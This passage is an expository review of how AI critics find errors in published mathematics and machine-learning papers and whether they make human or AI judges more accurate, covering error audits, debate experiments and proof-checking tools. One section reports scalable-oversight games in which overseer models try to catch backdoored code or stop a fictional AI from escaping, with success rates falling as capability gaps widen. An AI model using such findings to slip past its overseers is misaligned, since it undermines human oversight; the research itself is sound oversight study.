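Experts already know about some errors that have not been reported in the literature. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes checking a few dozen published papers with AI. One was a 2023 paper that Castillo-Ramirez had written with his former student Ramón Ruiz-Medina, and he had long wondered about a calculation in its last section. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribes the kernels of some maps, and that the theorem still seems to hold with the description corrected.

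Ruiz-Medina had pointed out the same published error a few months earlier. According to Castillo-Ramirez, many mistakes that experts know about never get written down, so a tester who searches only the published literature will sometimes credit a critic with a discovery somebody had already made. The case is still useful evidence, because the model independently found a real error.

### Errors on pages that few people had read

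*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study that reports how many of the possible errors flagged by AI were checked by people. It covered 2,500 papers that referees had accepted for NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading AI conferences, and the journal TMLR. Its critic ran GPT-5 in two passes. The first looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or a table that contradicts the text. The second examined each reported mistake, discarded the ones it judged to be false alarms, and marked as substantive those that could change a result or mislead a typical reader.

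The critic reported at least one mistake in 2,481 of the papers and an average of 4.66 per paper. To find out how many of these were real, the researchers drew 60 papers at random from those with at least one reported mistake marked substantive, and divided the checking among themselves. They confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes reported in these papers (83.2%) and rated 86 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive.

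Three of the faulty proofs that Bianchi and colleagues describe in detail are in appendices. Conference reviewers generally don't have to read appendices and have little time to. ICLR received 1,013 submissions in 2018 and 19,619 for 2026. The study has no data on which pages reviewers read, but it would not be surprising if only the authors had read those proofs line by line.

In another of their examples, a 2018 paper said on page 6 that a public dataset contained 30 million pairs of phrases, when it contained about 0.3 million. Any reviewer could have read that sentence, but only someone who knew the dataset would have noticed the error. The critic had no search tool, so it must have learned the correct figure in training.

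FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Few other people had read them, because Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, keeps nearly all of them private. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by 11 May 2026. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but held back new scores until people had reviewed the problems thoroughly.

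The corrected set came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 147 of 350 (42%). The flags had suggested about a third, or 117, so the final count was roughly 30 higher. The human reviewers may have found errors that the critic missed, or the 42% may include errors that were not fatal. Epoch does not break down the total by who found each error.

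Errors like these are hard to notice in a benchmark because a model that solves a problem with a wrong reference answer gets no credit, and the result looks the same as failure on a hard problem. Epoch AI had already found faults in two problems while testing GPT-5.2, and some versions of the model should have received credit for solving both, according to its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

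### Slips, missing hypotheses and false theorems

The errors that critics found in these cases differ greatly in how much damage they do.

| Kind of error | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A proof has an equals sign where it needs "at most" | Change the symbol |
| Missing hypothesis | Bhargava's theorem fails for n = 2 | Add the condition n ≥ 3 |
| Faulty proof of a claim that may be true | The proof of Theorem 17 misdescribes some kernels | Correct the argument |
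| False theorem | A theorem about neural networks has a counterexample | Weaken or withdraw the claim |

Slips are the most common mistakes AI critics have found. Of the 263 mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed, 177 were not substantive. One paper included a proof meant to show that a measure of a matrix's size obeys the triangle inequality, which says that the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes. The proof stated that the two were equal. The critic pointed out the error and proposed the right symbol. The proof works with that change and a missing absolute value restored.

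The critic's repairs were less reliable than its objections. Bianchi and colleagues looked at 240 confirmed mistakes. The critic proposed a fix for 207 of them and said it had no immediate fix for the other 33. Of the proposed fixes, 157 were correct, which is 76% of the fixes and 65% of all the mistakes.

Nine of the ten slips in the *Annals* papers are missing hypotheses. A theorem with a missing hypothesis is false as written, so a critic that rejects it is, strictly speaking, right. But a judge who discarded the paper for that reason would lose a sound result. The judge needs to know what condition would repair the theorem and whether the authors would consider it obvious.

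The clearest false theorem is in an ICLR 2021 paper on graph neural networks, which process sets of nodes joined by links. Each node starts with a number, the network updates the numbers, and a final step combines them into a summary of the graph. According to the theorem, two different graphs always get different summaries if every function in the network gives different outputs for different inputs. The proof assumed that if two summaries match, the numbers at corresponding nodes must match. The critic objected that the summary is an unordered collection, so it doesn't record which number came from which node.

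The researcher who checked this objection then built a counterexample. One graph has two unconnected nodes with the numbers 0 and 2, and the other has two unconnected nodes with 1 and 3. The network's update swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The summary collects each node's number before and after the update:

- In the first graph, 0 and 2 become 1 and 3, so the summary contains 0, 1, 2 and 3.
- In the second graph, 1 and 3 become 0 and 2, so the summary contains 0, 1, 2 and 3 again.

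The two graphs are different but get the same summary, so the theorem is false. The critic found the bad step, and a person showed that the claim itself was wrong.

An AI critic flagged an error in an ICLR 2020 paper on optimal control, the study of how to choose actions over time. The paper used a model to predict the effect of each action, and claimed that the model's average error under any way of choosing actions is at most a fixed multiple of its average error on random actions. The claim fails if, for example, actions are numbers between 0 and 1 and the model is perfect except at 0.3. Random actions have zero probability of landing exactly on 0.3, so the model's average error on them is zero, but a controller that always chooses 0.3 gets the wrong prediction every time. According to the researcher who checked the flag, this mistake invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical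 results.

The critic's ratings of how serious an error was often differed from people's. The critic marked 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive and the researchers marked 86, but only 62 were on both lists. The critic rated 24 mistakes as minor that the researchers considered substantive. One was the claim that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices (the matrix counterpart of non-negative numbers) is always positive semidefinite. The researchers also disagreed among themselves about which mistakes were substantive, so they advise treating the exact counts with caution.

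Castillo-Ramirez reports that the AI flagged a mistake in five of his few dozen papers, and that he confirmed all five. Some of the flags were counterexamples to published theorems, though he does not say how many. He could check a flag in minutes when it included a lemma and a value for which the lemma failed.

### How far people checked the flags

Bianchi and colleagues' critic raised about 11,650 flags in the 2,500 papers, and people checked 316 of them, fewer than 3%. All 316 came from papers with at least one flag that the critic had marked as substantive. Between 24% and 36% of the papers at each venue had such a flag. In the remaining papers, the share of flags that are right may be higher or lower than 83%.

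The people who confirmed the critic's flags had also built the critic, and they read its explanation before giving a verdict. This hardly matters for a wrong formula, since anyone can redo the calculation, but it could matter more for a statement that is merely imprecise. An independent group that did not know which objections came from the critic would give a more reliable figure.

The study's best-known finding, that mistakes are becoming more common, also depends on unchecked flags. The average number of flagged mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't fully explain this, because the number also rose when the researchers gave the critic only the first ten pages. But the 60 checked papers are too few to show whether the critic was equally precise in every year.

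Some of the 53 false alarms had simple causes. One paper used the letter Z for a list of probabilities and defined it clearly, but the critic objected, apparently because authors usually use Z for something else. In another case, the software that converts a PDF into text had dropped a square root, so a correct rate of 1/√n became 1/n. The critic also misread an algorithm because the conversion had blurred its indentation. Bianchi and colleagues found they could usually recognise conversion errors from the critic's explanation.

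Castillo-Ramirez's score of five out of five is higher but rests on much less evidence. If each objection had a 55% chance of being right, all five would be right about 5% of the time (0.55⁵), so his result is compatible with a critic that is wrong nearly half the time. He also chose papers in his own research areas, where he could easily judge the objections.

The largest run is also the least thoroughly checked. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reports an automated analysis of more than 65,000 mathematical papers from arXiv, a preprint server that does not referee papers. The system, which Rivin built with the help of GPT-5 and Claude, writes its own proof of a result, compares it with the author's, and gives a verdict such as "paper wrong, model correct" or "both wrong". The reported share of papers with errors ranges from 3.6% in geometric topology to 13.6% in the history category.

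Rivin, a mathematician, chose mathematics partly because he could better validate the output. But he doesn't say how many flags he or anyone else checked, and the verdicts he prints are the system's own. He gives the total number of papers as 37,000 in the abstract and 65,000 in the conclusion, while the papers in his main table add up to 48,996, with 4,917 reported errors. He also gives the error rate in category theory as 6.1% in some places and 0% in others.

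If the system wrongly flagged one sound paper in twenty, nearly half of the 4,917 reported errors would be false alarms. Nobody has measured its false-rejection rate, but in category theory the system judged its own proofs wrong for 8.5% of the theorems.

Its most striking claim is that seven papers by Leonhard Euler contain errors. The verdict on four of them is "both wrong". One concerns Euler's statement about when an infinite sum of powers of x has a finite expression. The system's counterexample uses the powers 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, and the sum does equal (1 + x)/(1 − x³). Rivin's account adds that the gaps between these exponents are unbounded, but no gap is larger than 2. The counterexample may still refute what Euler wrote, but a person checking the explanation by hand would have noticed this mistake within a minute.

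Even when the system correctly identifies an error in one of these texts, the error might not be Euler's, because modern editors and translators prepared the versions it read and could have introduced mistakes. Rivin's study shows that a system can produce verdicts on tens of thousands of papers, but not how many of those papers contain errors.

### Checks before submission

Conferences have begun to offer AI checks while authors can still change their papers. The first trial was at STOC 2026, the Annual ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors feedback before the deadline from a tool that runs on Google's Gemini model and that its developers had optimised for mathematical rigour. According to Google Research's *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer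 scientists*, the trial tested whether an AI tool could help authors, before review, to deal with the simple errors, inconsistent variables and subtle logical gaps that often slow research down.

Woodruff told authors in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* that taking part was optional and that the programme committee would not see the feedback. NeurIPS (2026) reports that in a survey afterwards, 94% of participants said they had found the feedback helpful and 85% said it had made their paper clearer. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, then ran the tool on about 4,500 papers between 14 and 26 January 2026, returning feedback within about half an hour and keeping it from reviewers. NeurIPS and ICLR have since offered the tool to their authors.

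These surveys measure whether authors liked the feedback. An author might find a report helpful because it improved the introduction, even if all its mathematical objections were wrong. The percentages also leave out authors who did not take part, and authors who chose to try an AI tool may view it more favourably than most.

Only the authors saw the reports, for the good reason that they would be less willing to submit a draft if a list of its faults might reach the committee. But this means nobody else can count how many errors the tool found or how many of its objections were right. There is therefore no public figure for flag precision, even though the tool checked thousands of drafts.

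The drafts also differ from the published papers in the other cases because no referee had read them. The authors had missed the errors that the tool found in their drafts, but a referee might have caught them later. To learn whether the tool finds errors that referees overlook, the organisers would need authors to leave their drafts unchanged, and could then compare the tool's objections with the referees' reports on the same text.

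Castillo-Ramirez proposes that journals offer an AI check when authors submit a paper, and that referees judge any concrete objections as part of their normal work. If the journals kept those judgements, they would have the record that the conference trials lack. He would also like each published paper to have a public page showing which mistakes people have reported, whether anyone has confirmed them, and whether the authors have fixed them.

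### Errors that the critics missed

None of these groups measured how many of the existing errors their critic missed. Bianchi and colleagues came closest by planting 90 errors in five of their own papers. The critic caught 60% of them, but critics often do better on planted errors than on natural ones, and the calculation excluded any errors already in the papers. Because the critic misses some errors, the researchers treat their count of mistakes as conservative, although unchecked false alarms inflate it.

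The *Annals* audit had three passes by two models, but Browning and colleagues report only the combined result. Without a count of new mistakes from each pass, it is unclear whether the critics were running out of mistakes to find. The audit covered the papers' theorem statements but not their proofs, so the 32 papers with no significant issue could still contain faulty arguments, even where outside teams have since proved the theorem in Lean.

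FrontierMath could provide a rare count of the errors an AI critic missed. The count would include any of the 147 faulty problems that people found after the AI review had passed them. To make this count possible, Epoch would only need to publish which problems the AI review had flagged.

The published cases probably also overstate how well critics perform, because someone who runs a critic on a few dozen papers and gets nothing, or only false alarms, has less reason to write about it than someone who finds five errors. Castillo-Ramirez asks other mathematicians to report how many papers they checked, how many flags they got and how many were real. Enough replies would give a fairer estimate of flag precision, but not a catch rate.

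Michael Rozynski, a reader of his article, suggested that critics might overlook some errors because language models learn from the mathematical literature, including its mistakes, and so may accept a false statement that many papers repeat. Another reader, Daniel Tan, replied that developers correct some of this in later training, when automated checkers and people assess the model's work. Neither reader offered data. Testing the idea would require reading a sample of the papers in which the critic found nothing, and Castillo-Ramirez estimates that certifying every proof in a single paper could take weeks.

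## Does an AI critic make a human judge more accurate?

A critic can find real errors and still leave the judge no more accurate. The judge may dismiss a correct objection, believe a mistaken one, or read less carefully because the critic found nothing. Testers therefore have to score the judge's verdicts as well as the critic's reports.

### What a fair comparison needs

Testers need to score the judge alone, the AI alone, and the judge with the AI on the same items. Suppose the judge alone is right on 55% of the items and the AI alone on 75%. A judge who just copies the AI's answers will improve by 20 points without supervising the AI at all. The judge adds to the AI's accuracy only if the two together score above 75%.

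The testers should also look separately at the items the AI got wrong. Oversight is meant to catch these mistakes, but a judge who copies the AI repeats all of them.

The early critique experiments by Saunders et al. and McAleese et al. mostly measured how many flaws people found. A person who finds more flaws may also believe more false alarms, so their verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate.

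*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, the pair usually did worse than the AI alone. The average shortfall disappeared when the reviewers looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

Bowman and colleagues' trial looks like an exception, because people working with a model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that on the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers on the rest.

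The potential of this strategy can be roughly calculated. On these four-option questions, a person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%, as the participants did alone. If that person instead copies the rest from a model that gets 66% of them right, the score rises to 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.66, or about 81%. That is more than the 75% the participants reached with the model, and it requires no ability to judge the model's arguments. The strategy stops working when the model knows everything the person knows.

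### People questioning a model

Recchia and colleagues chose questions on subjects that participants would know little about. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, questioned GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also read two arguments that the model had written beforehand, one for each answer.

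| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants alone | 55% |
| Model alone | 75% |
| Participants after questioning the model | 71% |
| – those who did not see the two arguments | 69% |
| – those who saw the two arguments | 73% |

People judged much more accurately with the model's help, but they would have been even more accurate if they had copied its answers. Among those who saw both arguments, the gap between their accuracy and the model's was small enough to be due to chance.

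Each of the 192 participants faced one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of them ended with the right answer. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, about a fifth of all 192 cases, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its responses. The other 12 were mostly slips and lucky guesses.

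Participants who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The same group had worse Brier scores, probably because people can get a good (low) score by confidently following a model that is right three times in four.

Looking for contradictions has an obvious limit. It fails against a model that is wrong consistently, and later models may contradict themselves less often.

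### How research made people surer of wrong answers

Participants in the chat study had a few minutes per question and could not look anything up. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question in their other study, where each freelancer worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

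Participants with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%. Ten other people who researched the questions without AI help also averaged 73%, though two of them beat all 106 assisted participants and two did worse than nearly all of them. Ten people are too few to show that GPT-4 lowered the others' scores. But combining people with the AI did not improve accuracy, since the AI alone, people alone and the two together all scored about the same.

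Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of the 39 participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. They suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, whether or not the answer depended on that claim.

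One of the Lojban questions shows how this can happen. Participants had to choose between two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differ in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 chose *klaku* and explained that *krixa* means "scream". Its list of six research questions began with the meanings of these two words, which determine the better translation. But two other questions were about phrases that appear in both translations. A participant who looks up those phrases and finds that GPT-4 explained them correctly learns nothing about which translation is better, but may well trust GPT-4 more. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions on the lists would help a non-expert.

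A useful critic directs the judge to the point that decides the verdict. GPT-4 gave research questions instead of objections, so this study is only weak evidence about critics that identify a wrong step. Neither study included mathematics, where a judge can often test a claim directly instead of looking for supporting sources.

### A critic in front of an AI judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a critic that raises objections, but with AI models as the judges. A strong model, the proposer, answers a problem. A critic then states whether it agrees with the answer, and the two argue over two rounds. A weaker model reads the exchange and decides whether the answer is correct. Because the critic may agree, neither model has to defend a position it would reject.

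The main baseline, called consultancy, has no critic, so the judge reads only the proposer's answer and its defence. In another baseline, the judge sees only the answer. The problems were 976 programming tasks, scored by hidden tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. Each F1 score combines the verdict's precision (how often it is right) with the share of relevant cases it catches. A judge who accepts every answer gets a macro-F1 of only 0.43 when 75% of the answers are right.

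The table shows how much macro-F1 rose with a critic, in points out of 100. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts that the judge reached by working through its own check.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
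| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (within noise) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (within noise) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where the judge became more accurate, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it.

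Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is more accurate than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which one mattered more.

Replacing the judge in the first pairing with a model as large as the critic hardly changed the judge's score with the critic, but raised its score without one from 0.69 to 0.81, so the critic's contribution fell from 14 points to 3.3. A critic's contribution therefore depends heavily on the judge, and the same critic could help a student much more than an expert. Giving the judge simpler instructions also halved the gain in the first pairing, again by improving the judge's score without a critic.

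In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening gave the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate, including the rebuttals. One independent critique is therefore enough, at least for a single verdict.

Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their main experiments because of what they saw in trial debates. In one, the proposer got the right final answer to an inequality problem, but its argument depended on an unproved claim about which sequence was the extreme case. The critic accepted the claim without testing it, and scoring by final answers would count the debate as a success.

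Faulty labels were also a problem. In earlier debates on another set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the answers that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced the rise to problems with the tests and task descriptions. For example, one task asked for a series of dates including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January that is ten dates, but the test required nine.

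### Checks that a person can get wrong

A critic's objection gives the judge something to test. When the critic has no objection, the judge has to decide how many successful checks justify accepting the claim. Zhang and colleagues work out that number for people who sometimes make mistakes while checking.

Their calculation needs two quantities. The chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim is q, and the chance that the person performs the check correctly is c, so the person gets it wrong with probability 1 − c. A false claim is certain to fail only when the person performs the check correctly and the check exposes the error, which happens with probability c(1 − q). Zhang and colleagues assume the worst about botched checks, namely that they always pass. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most:

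1 − c(1 − q)

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%, they accept only when enough checks have passed that the product of these probabilities is below 0.05. This guarantee holds however the AI answers, as long as q and c are correct in every round.

Checking a matrix product is a good example. Suppose an AI claims that the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), multiplied by the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), gives the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (4, 5). The last entry should be 3. The person picks a random column of zeros and ones and multiplies both sides by it, instead of redoing the original multiplication.

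- The column (1, 0) gives (2, 4) on both sides, so the check passes.
- The column (0, 1) gives (1, 3) on the left and (1, 5) on the right, so the check fails.

The column (1, 1) also exposes the error, but (0, 0) does not. Two of the four columns expose it, so q is 1/2. Rūsiņš Freivalds devised this test in 1977. For matrices of any size, at least half of the columns expose a wrong product.

The table shows what happens with different values of c, assuming that the AI always gives the person what they need for the check.

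| Chance that the person performs a check correctly | Passes needed to keep false acceptance below 5% | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 70% | 7 | 8% |

A less reliable person needs only a few more checks to guard against false claims, but each extra check is another chance to wrongly reject a true one. The last column is a worst case, because some faulty checks will pass a true claim anyway.

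Several short checks can be more reliable than one long one. In Zhang and colleagues' example with 20-by-20 matrices, a person who does each short check correctly about 99% of the time accepts a false product at most 3.3% of the time after five checks. Multiplying the matrices in full is an exact test, but the person is assumed to do it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so they could accept a false product up to 6.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues assume all of these reliability rates and acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people can perform such checks reliably.

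The calculation is much less favourable for ordinary proofs. Suppose a proof has 40 steps, one of them wrong, and the person checks steps at random with 90% reliability. Each check exposes the error with probability 0.9/40, so they would need 132 checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Reading every step once would expose the error 90% of the time with less than a third of the work. These figures hold only if people can judge steps in isolation. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

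Questions that the person thinks of during the conversation, or that the AI suggests, do not count towards accepting the claim, because nobody knows how likely they are to expose an error. They are still useful, since one failed check is enough to reject it.

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model questioned another without these formal checks. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong first answers and 67% of its right ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set, it accepted 32% of the wrong ones and 25% of the right ones, so its approval no longer indicated that an answer was right.

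### What happens as the gap widens

Haiku's failure on the harder questions raises the question of how oversight holds up as the AI pulls further ahead of the judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which an overseer, the Guard, tries to catch or stop an opponent called Houdini. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Guard's rating in the game is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is:

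1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. A Guard rated 400 points below Houdini wins one game in eleven, or 9%.

Engels and colleagues distinguish a model's rating in one game from its general ability, which they measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They assume that skill at a game rises with general ability only within a certain range, because models below it can't play at all and models above it already play as well as anyone can.

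They then calculated the chance of success for a chain of oversight, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so the chances multiply. The table gives the results when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debating models is right | 51.7% |
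| Mafia | Work out through discussion which player is the secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The chances fall further when the system at the end of the chain is stronger.

Adding links to an oversight chain helps only if the game favours the overseer. Suppose skill at the game rises point for point with general ability and neither side has a built-in advantage. One overseer facing a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two 200-point links, each succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time. If the rules instead give the overseer a 400-point advantage, a chain of one link succeeds 50% of the time, two links 58% and three links 56%.

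Debate performed best because stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. Recchia and colleagues caution that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the stronger judges may have known more of the answers. They also cite an experiment in which an AI adviser had to argue for an assigned answer. Judges agreed with stronger advisers more often and became less accurate.

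Engels and colleagues' games had only language models as players, and none involved mathematics. But their idea of a ceiling on skill fits some mathematical checks well. Anyone who can multiply 41 by 41 can confirm that n² + n + 41 is not prime at n = 40, however capable the AI arguing otherwise. A long argument that only a specialist can follow has no such ceiling.

### False flags, over-reliance and objections a judge can check

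None of the experiments above had mathematicians or students grade proofs with and without an AI critic, so their results apply to proofs only by analogy. How far the analogy holds depends on what a judge has to know to test an objection. In *Ascertaining Learning*, an essay on teaching university mathematics, Osano (2026) raises the worry that students cannot critique a proof they could not have constructed. Osano thinks that some kinds of checking take little effort while others take nearly as much skill as doing the work, and proposes that students delegate to AI only what they can check independently. The essay reports no experiment, but the distinction applies to critics too. A student can confirm a counterexample by arithmetic, but it may take a specialist to decide whether a cited theorem covers the case at hand.

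The earlier scoring example shows how much this ability matters. Its critic reads 1,000 proofs and rejects 60 of the 100 flawed ones and 20 of the 900 sound ones. A judge who copies the critic will reject the same 80. A judge who tests each objection and reaches the right conclusion 95% of the time will reject 57 flawed proofs and only one sound one. If the objections are so vague or technical that the judge is right only 60% of the time, the judge will reject 36 flawed proofs and 8 sound ones. This judge wrongly rejects 12 fewer sound proofs than one who copies the critic, but also misses 24 flawed proofs that the critic caught.

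False flags also take time to reject. In Bianchi and colleagues' review of conference papers, about one flag in six was wrong. That rate is tolerable when a judge can check a flag in a minute by recomputing a formula, but much less so when each check takes an afternoon.

Over-reliance on the critic causes experts to miss errors in the 40 flawed proofs that it passed. Suppose an expert working alone would catch 60 of the 100 flawed proofs. If the expert reads the unflagged proofs as carefully as they would alone and still catches 60% of the errors, they will find 24 of the 40, which brings the total to 81. If the expert trusts the critic and catches only 10%, the total is 61, one more than without the critic. The figure of 81 is probably optimistic, because errors that a critic misses are likely to be harder for people to find too.

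Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that people do relax in this way. In a fact-checking experiment, explanations from a language model made people faster but led them to accept wrong answers when the explanation was convincing. In other work they cite, making people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. A journal could apply this by asking referees to record a verdict before opening the critic's report. Referees would still have to read the whole proof, so the critic could improve the verdict but would save no time.

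## What changes when the proof was written by an AI system?

Referees can usually assume that a colleague's proof hasn't been filtered through an AI critic. When an AI system wrote the proof, its developer may have used a critic much like the referee's to check drafts, discarded the drafts that failed, and even trained the system on the critic's verdicts. The referee's critic may then catch a far smaller share of the errors in these proofs than it caught in tests on other proofs.

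### Errors that author and critic both miss

If the author and the critic are the same language model, or were trained on much the same texts, a false step that looked right to the author will probably look right to the critic. Rereading the proof doesn't help with such an error, because the critic misses it for the same reason each time. In three cases from 2026, OSVerify, which proposes errors and then checks each one, found mistakes in AI-written proofs that other AI critics had accepted.

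*On The Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) describes how prompting OpenAI's models led to a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for more than 50 years. The conjecture is that the Manin constant, a whole number attached to certain elliptic curves, is always 1 or −1. Chi used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to run 12 separate checks on a draft, and none of them found a mistake. Liu then ran OSVerify with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found one. The draft included the false claim that a certain power series has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve over the p-adic numbers, a number system built around divisibility by a prime p. The error affected three places in the paper. OSVerify suggested a fix, and a later run with GPT-6 Astra found nothing further.

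If each of the 12 checks had a 22% chance of catching the error, all 12 would miss it only about 5% of the time (0.78¹²), so the real chance per check was probably lower. Half-blind critics from two companies missed the error, while an older model from the same company as the proof's author caught it, so the search method may have mattered more than the model. But this was one success in one run, and Chi and colleagues report no ordinary reading by GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison.

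In the second case, Tang used AI to write a proof of a conjecture by Kamnitzer that two constructions in representation theory, the Mirković–Vilonen basis and the theta basis, give the same result. Liu recounts that GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) reviewed it, and OSVerify then caught a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof.

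The third case covers 11 preprints by OpenAI, each claiming progress on a central problem. Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked. The main conclusions survived revision, so these errors did less damage than the ones in Tang's manuscript. According to Liu, OSVerify ran on GPT-6 Astra for these reviews, so an OpenAI model was able to recognise the mistakes. This again suggests that part of the problem is in the search for errors.

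The evidence comes mainly from people with an interest in OSVerify. Shurui Liu helped develop the tool, co-wrote the Manin paper, ran the check that found its error, and wrote the notes that describe the Kamnitzer case. In the OSVerify paper, Fan Nie and colleagues say that human experts confirmed the mistakes in the 11 preprints, but they don't name the experts. Chi and colleagues accepted the error in their draft and thank two well-known number theorists for suggestions, but don't say that either confirmed the error. Liu doesn't say who confirmed the errors in Tang's manuscript.

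The Manin error is the easiest for an outsider to judge, because the paper states the false claim. A curve over the p-adic numbers need not have rational coefficients, so a specialist could probably settle the objection quickly. The three cases can't show how often critics miss the same errors. Liu labels his table of comparisons "selected results", and he would have had little reason to include a case in which an ordinary critic found an error that OSVerify missed. None of the three accounts gives the number of mistaken objections that OSVerify raised.

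### Only the survivors reach the reader

Suppose an AI system writes 100 candidate proofs, of which 10 are sound. A critic passes all 10 and catches 90% of the flawed ones. It misses 9, so nearly half of the 19 proofs that reach the reader are wrong.

A second critic may or may not help. The table assumes it, like the first, passes all the sound proofs and would have caught 90% of the original 90 flawed ones.

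| Second critic | Flawed proofs left | Share of remaining proofs that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Has the same blind spots as the first | 9 | 47% |
| Catches half of what the first missed | 4.5 | 31% |
| Makes its mistakes independently of the first | 0.9 | 8% |

These three critics would score identically on the original candidates. To tell them apart, testers have to score them on proofs the first critic has already passed.

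The selection is stronger when a system keeps trying until the critic approves a proof. For a first attempt at a problem, Liu suggests running OSVerify and the proof-writing system Rethlas with one to three parallel branches and 20 rounds. If a critic wrongly passes 2% of flawed attempts, a system that makes 20 independent attempts at a problem it cannot solve will get a proof approved 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). If the critic wrongly passes 10%, the figure is 88%.

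Real attempts aren't independent, because the system revises each one in response to the critic's objections. This can turn a flawed proof into a sound one. Nie and colleagues used OSVerify in such a loop to prove three open statements in the Langlands program, a set of conjectures linking number theory to other fields, and they report that experts confirmed the proofs. But a revision may fix only the errors that the critic noticed. The reviewers had no objections left after GPT-6 Pro revised Tang's manuscript, but the proof was still broken.

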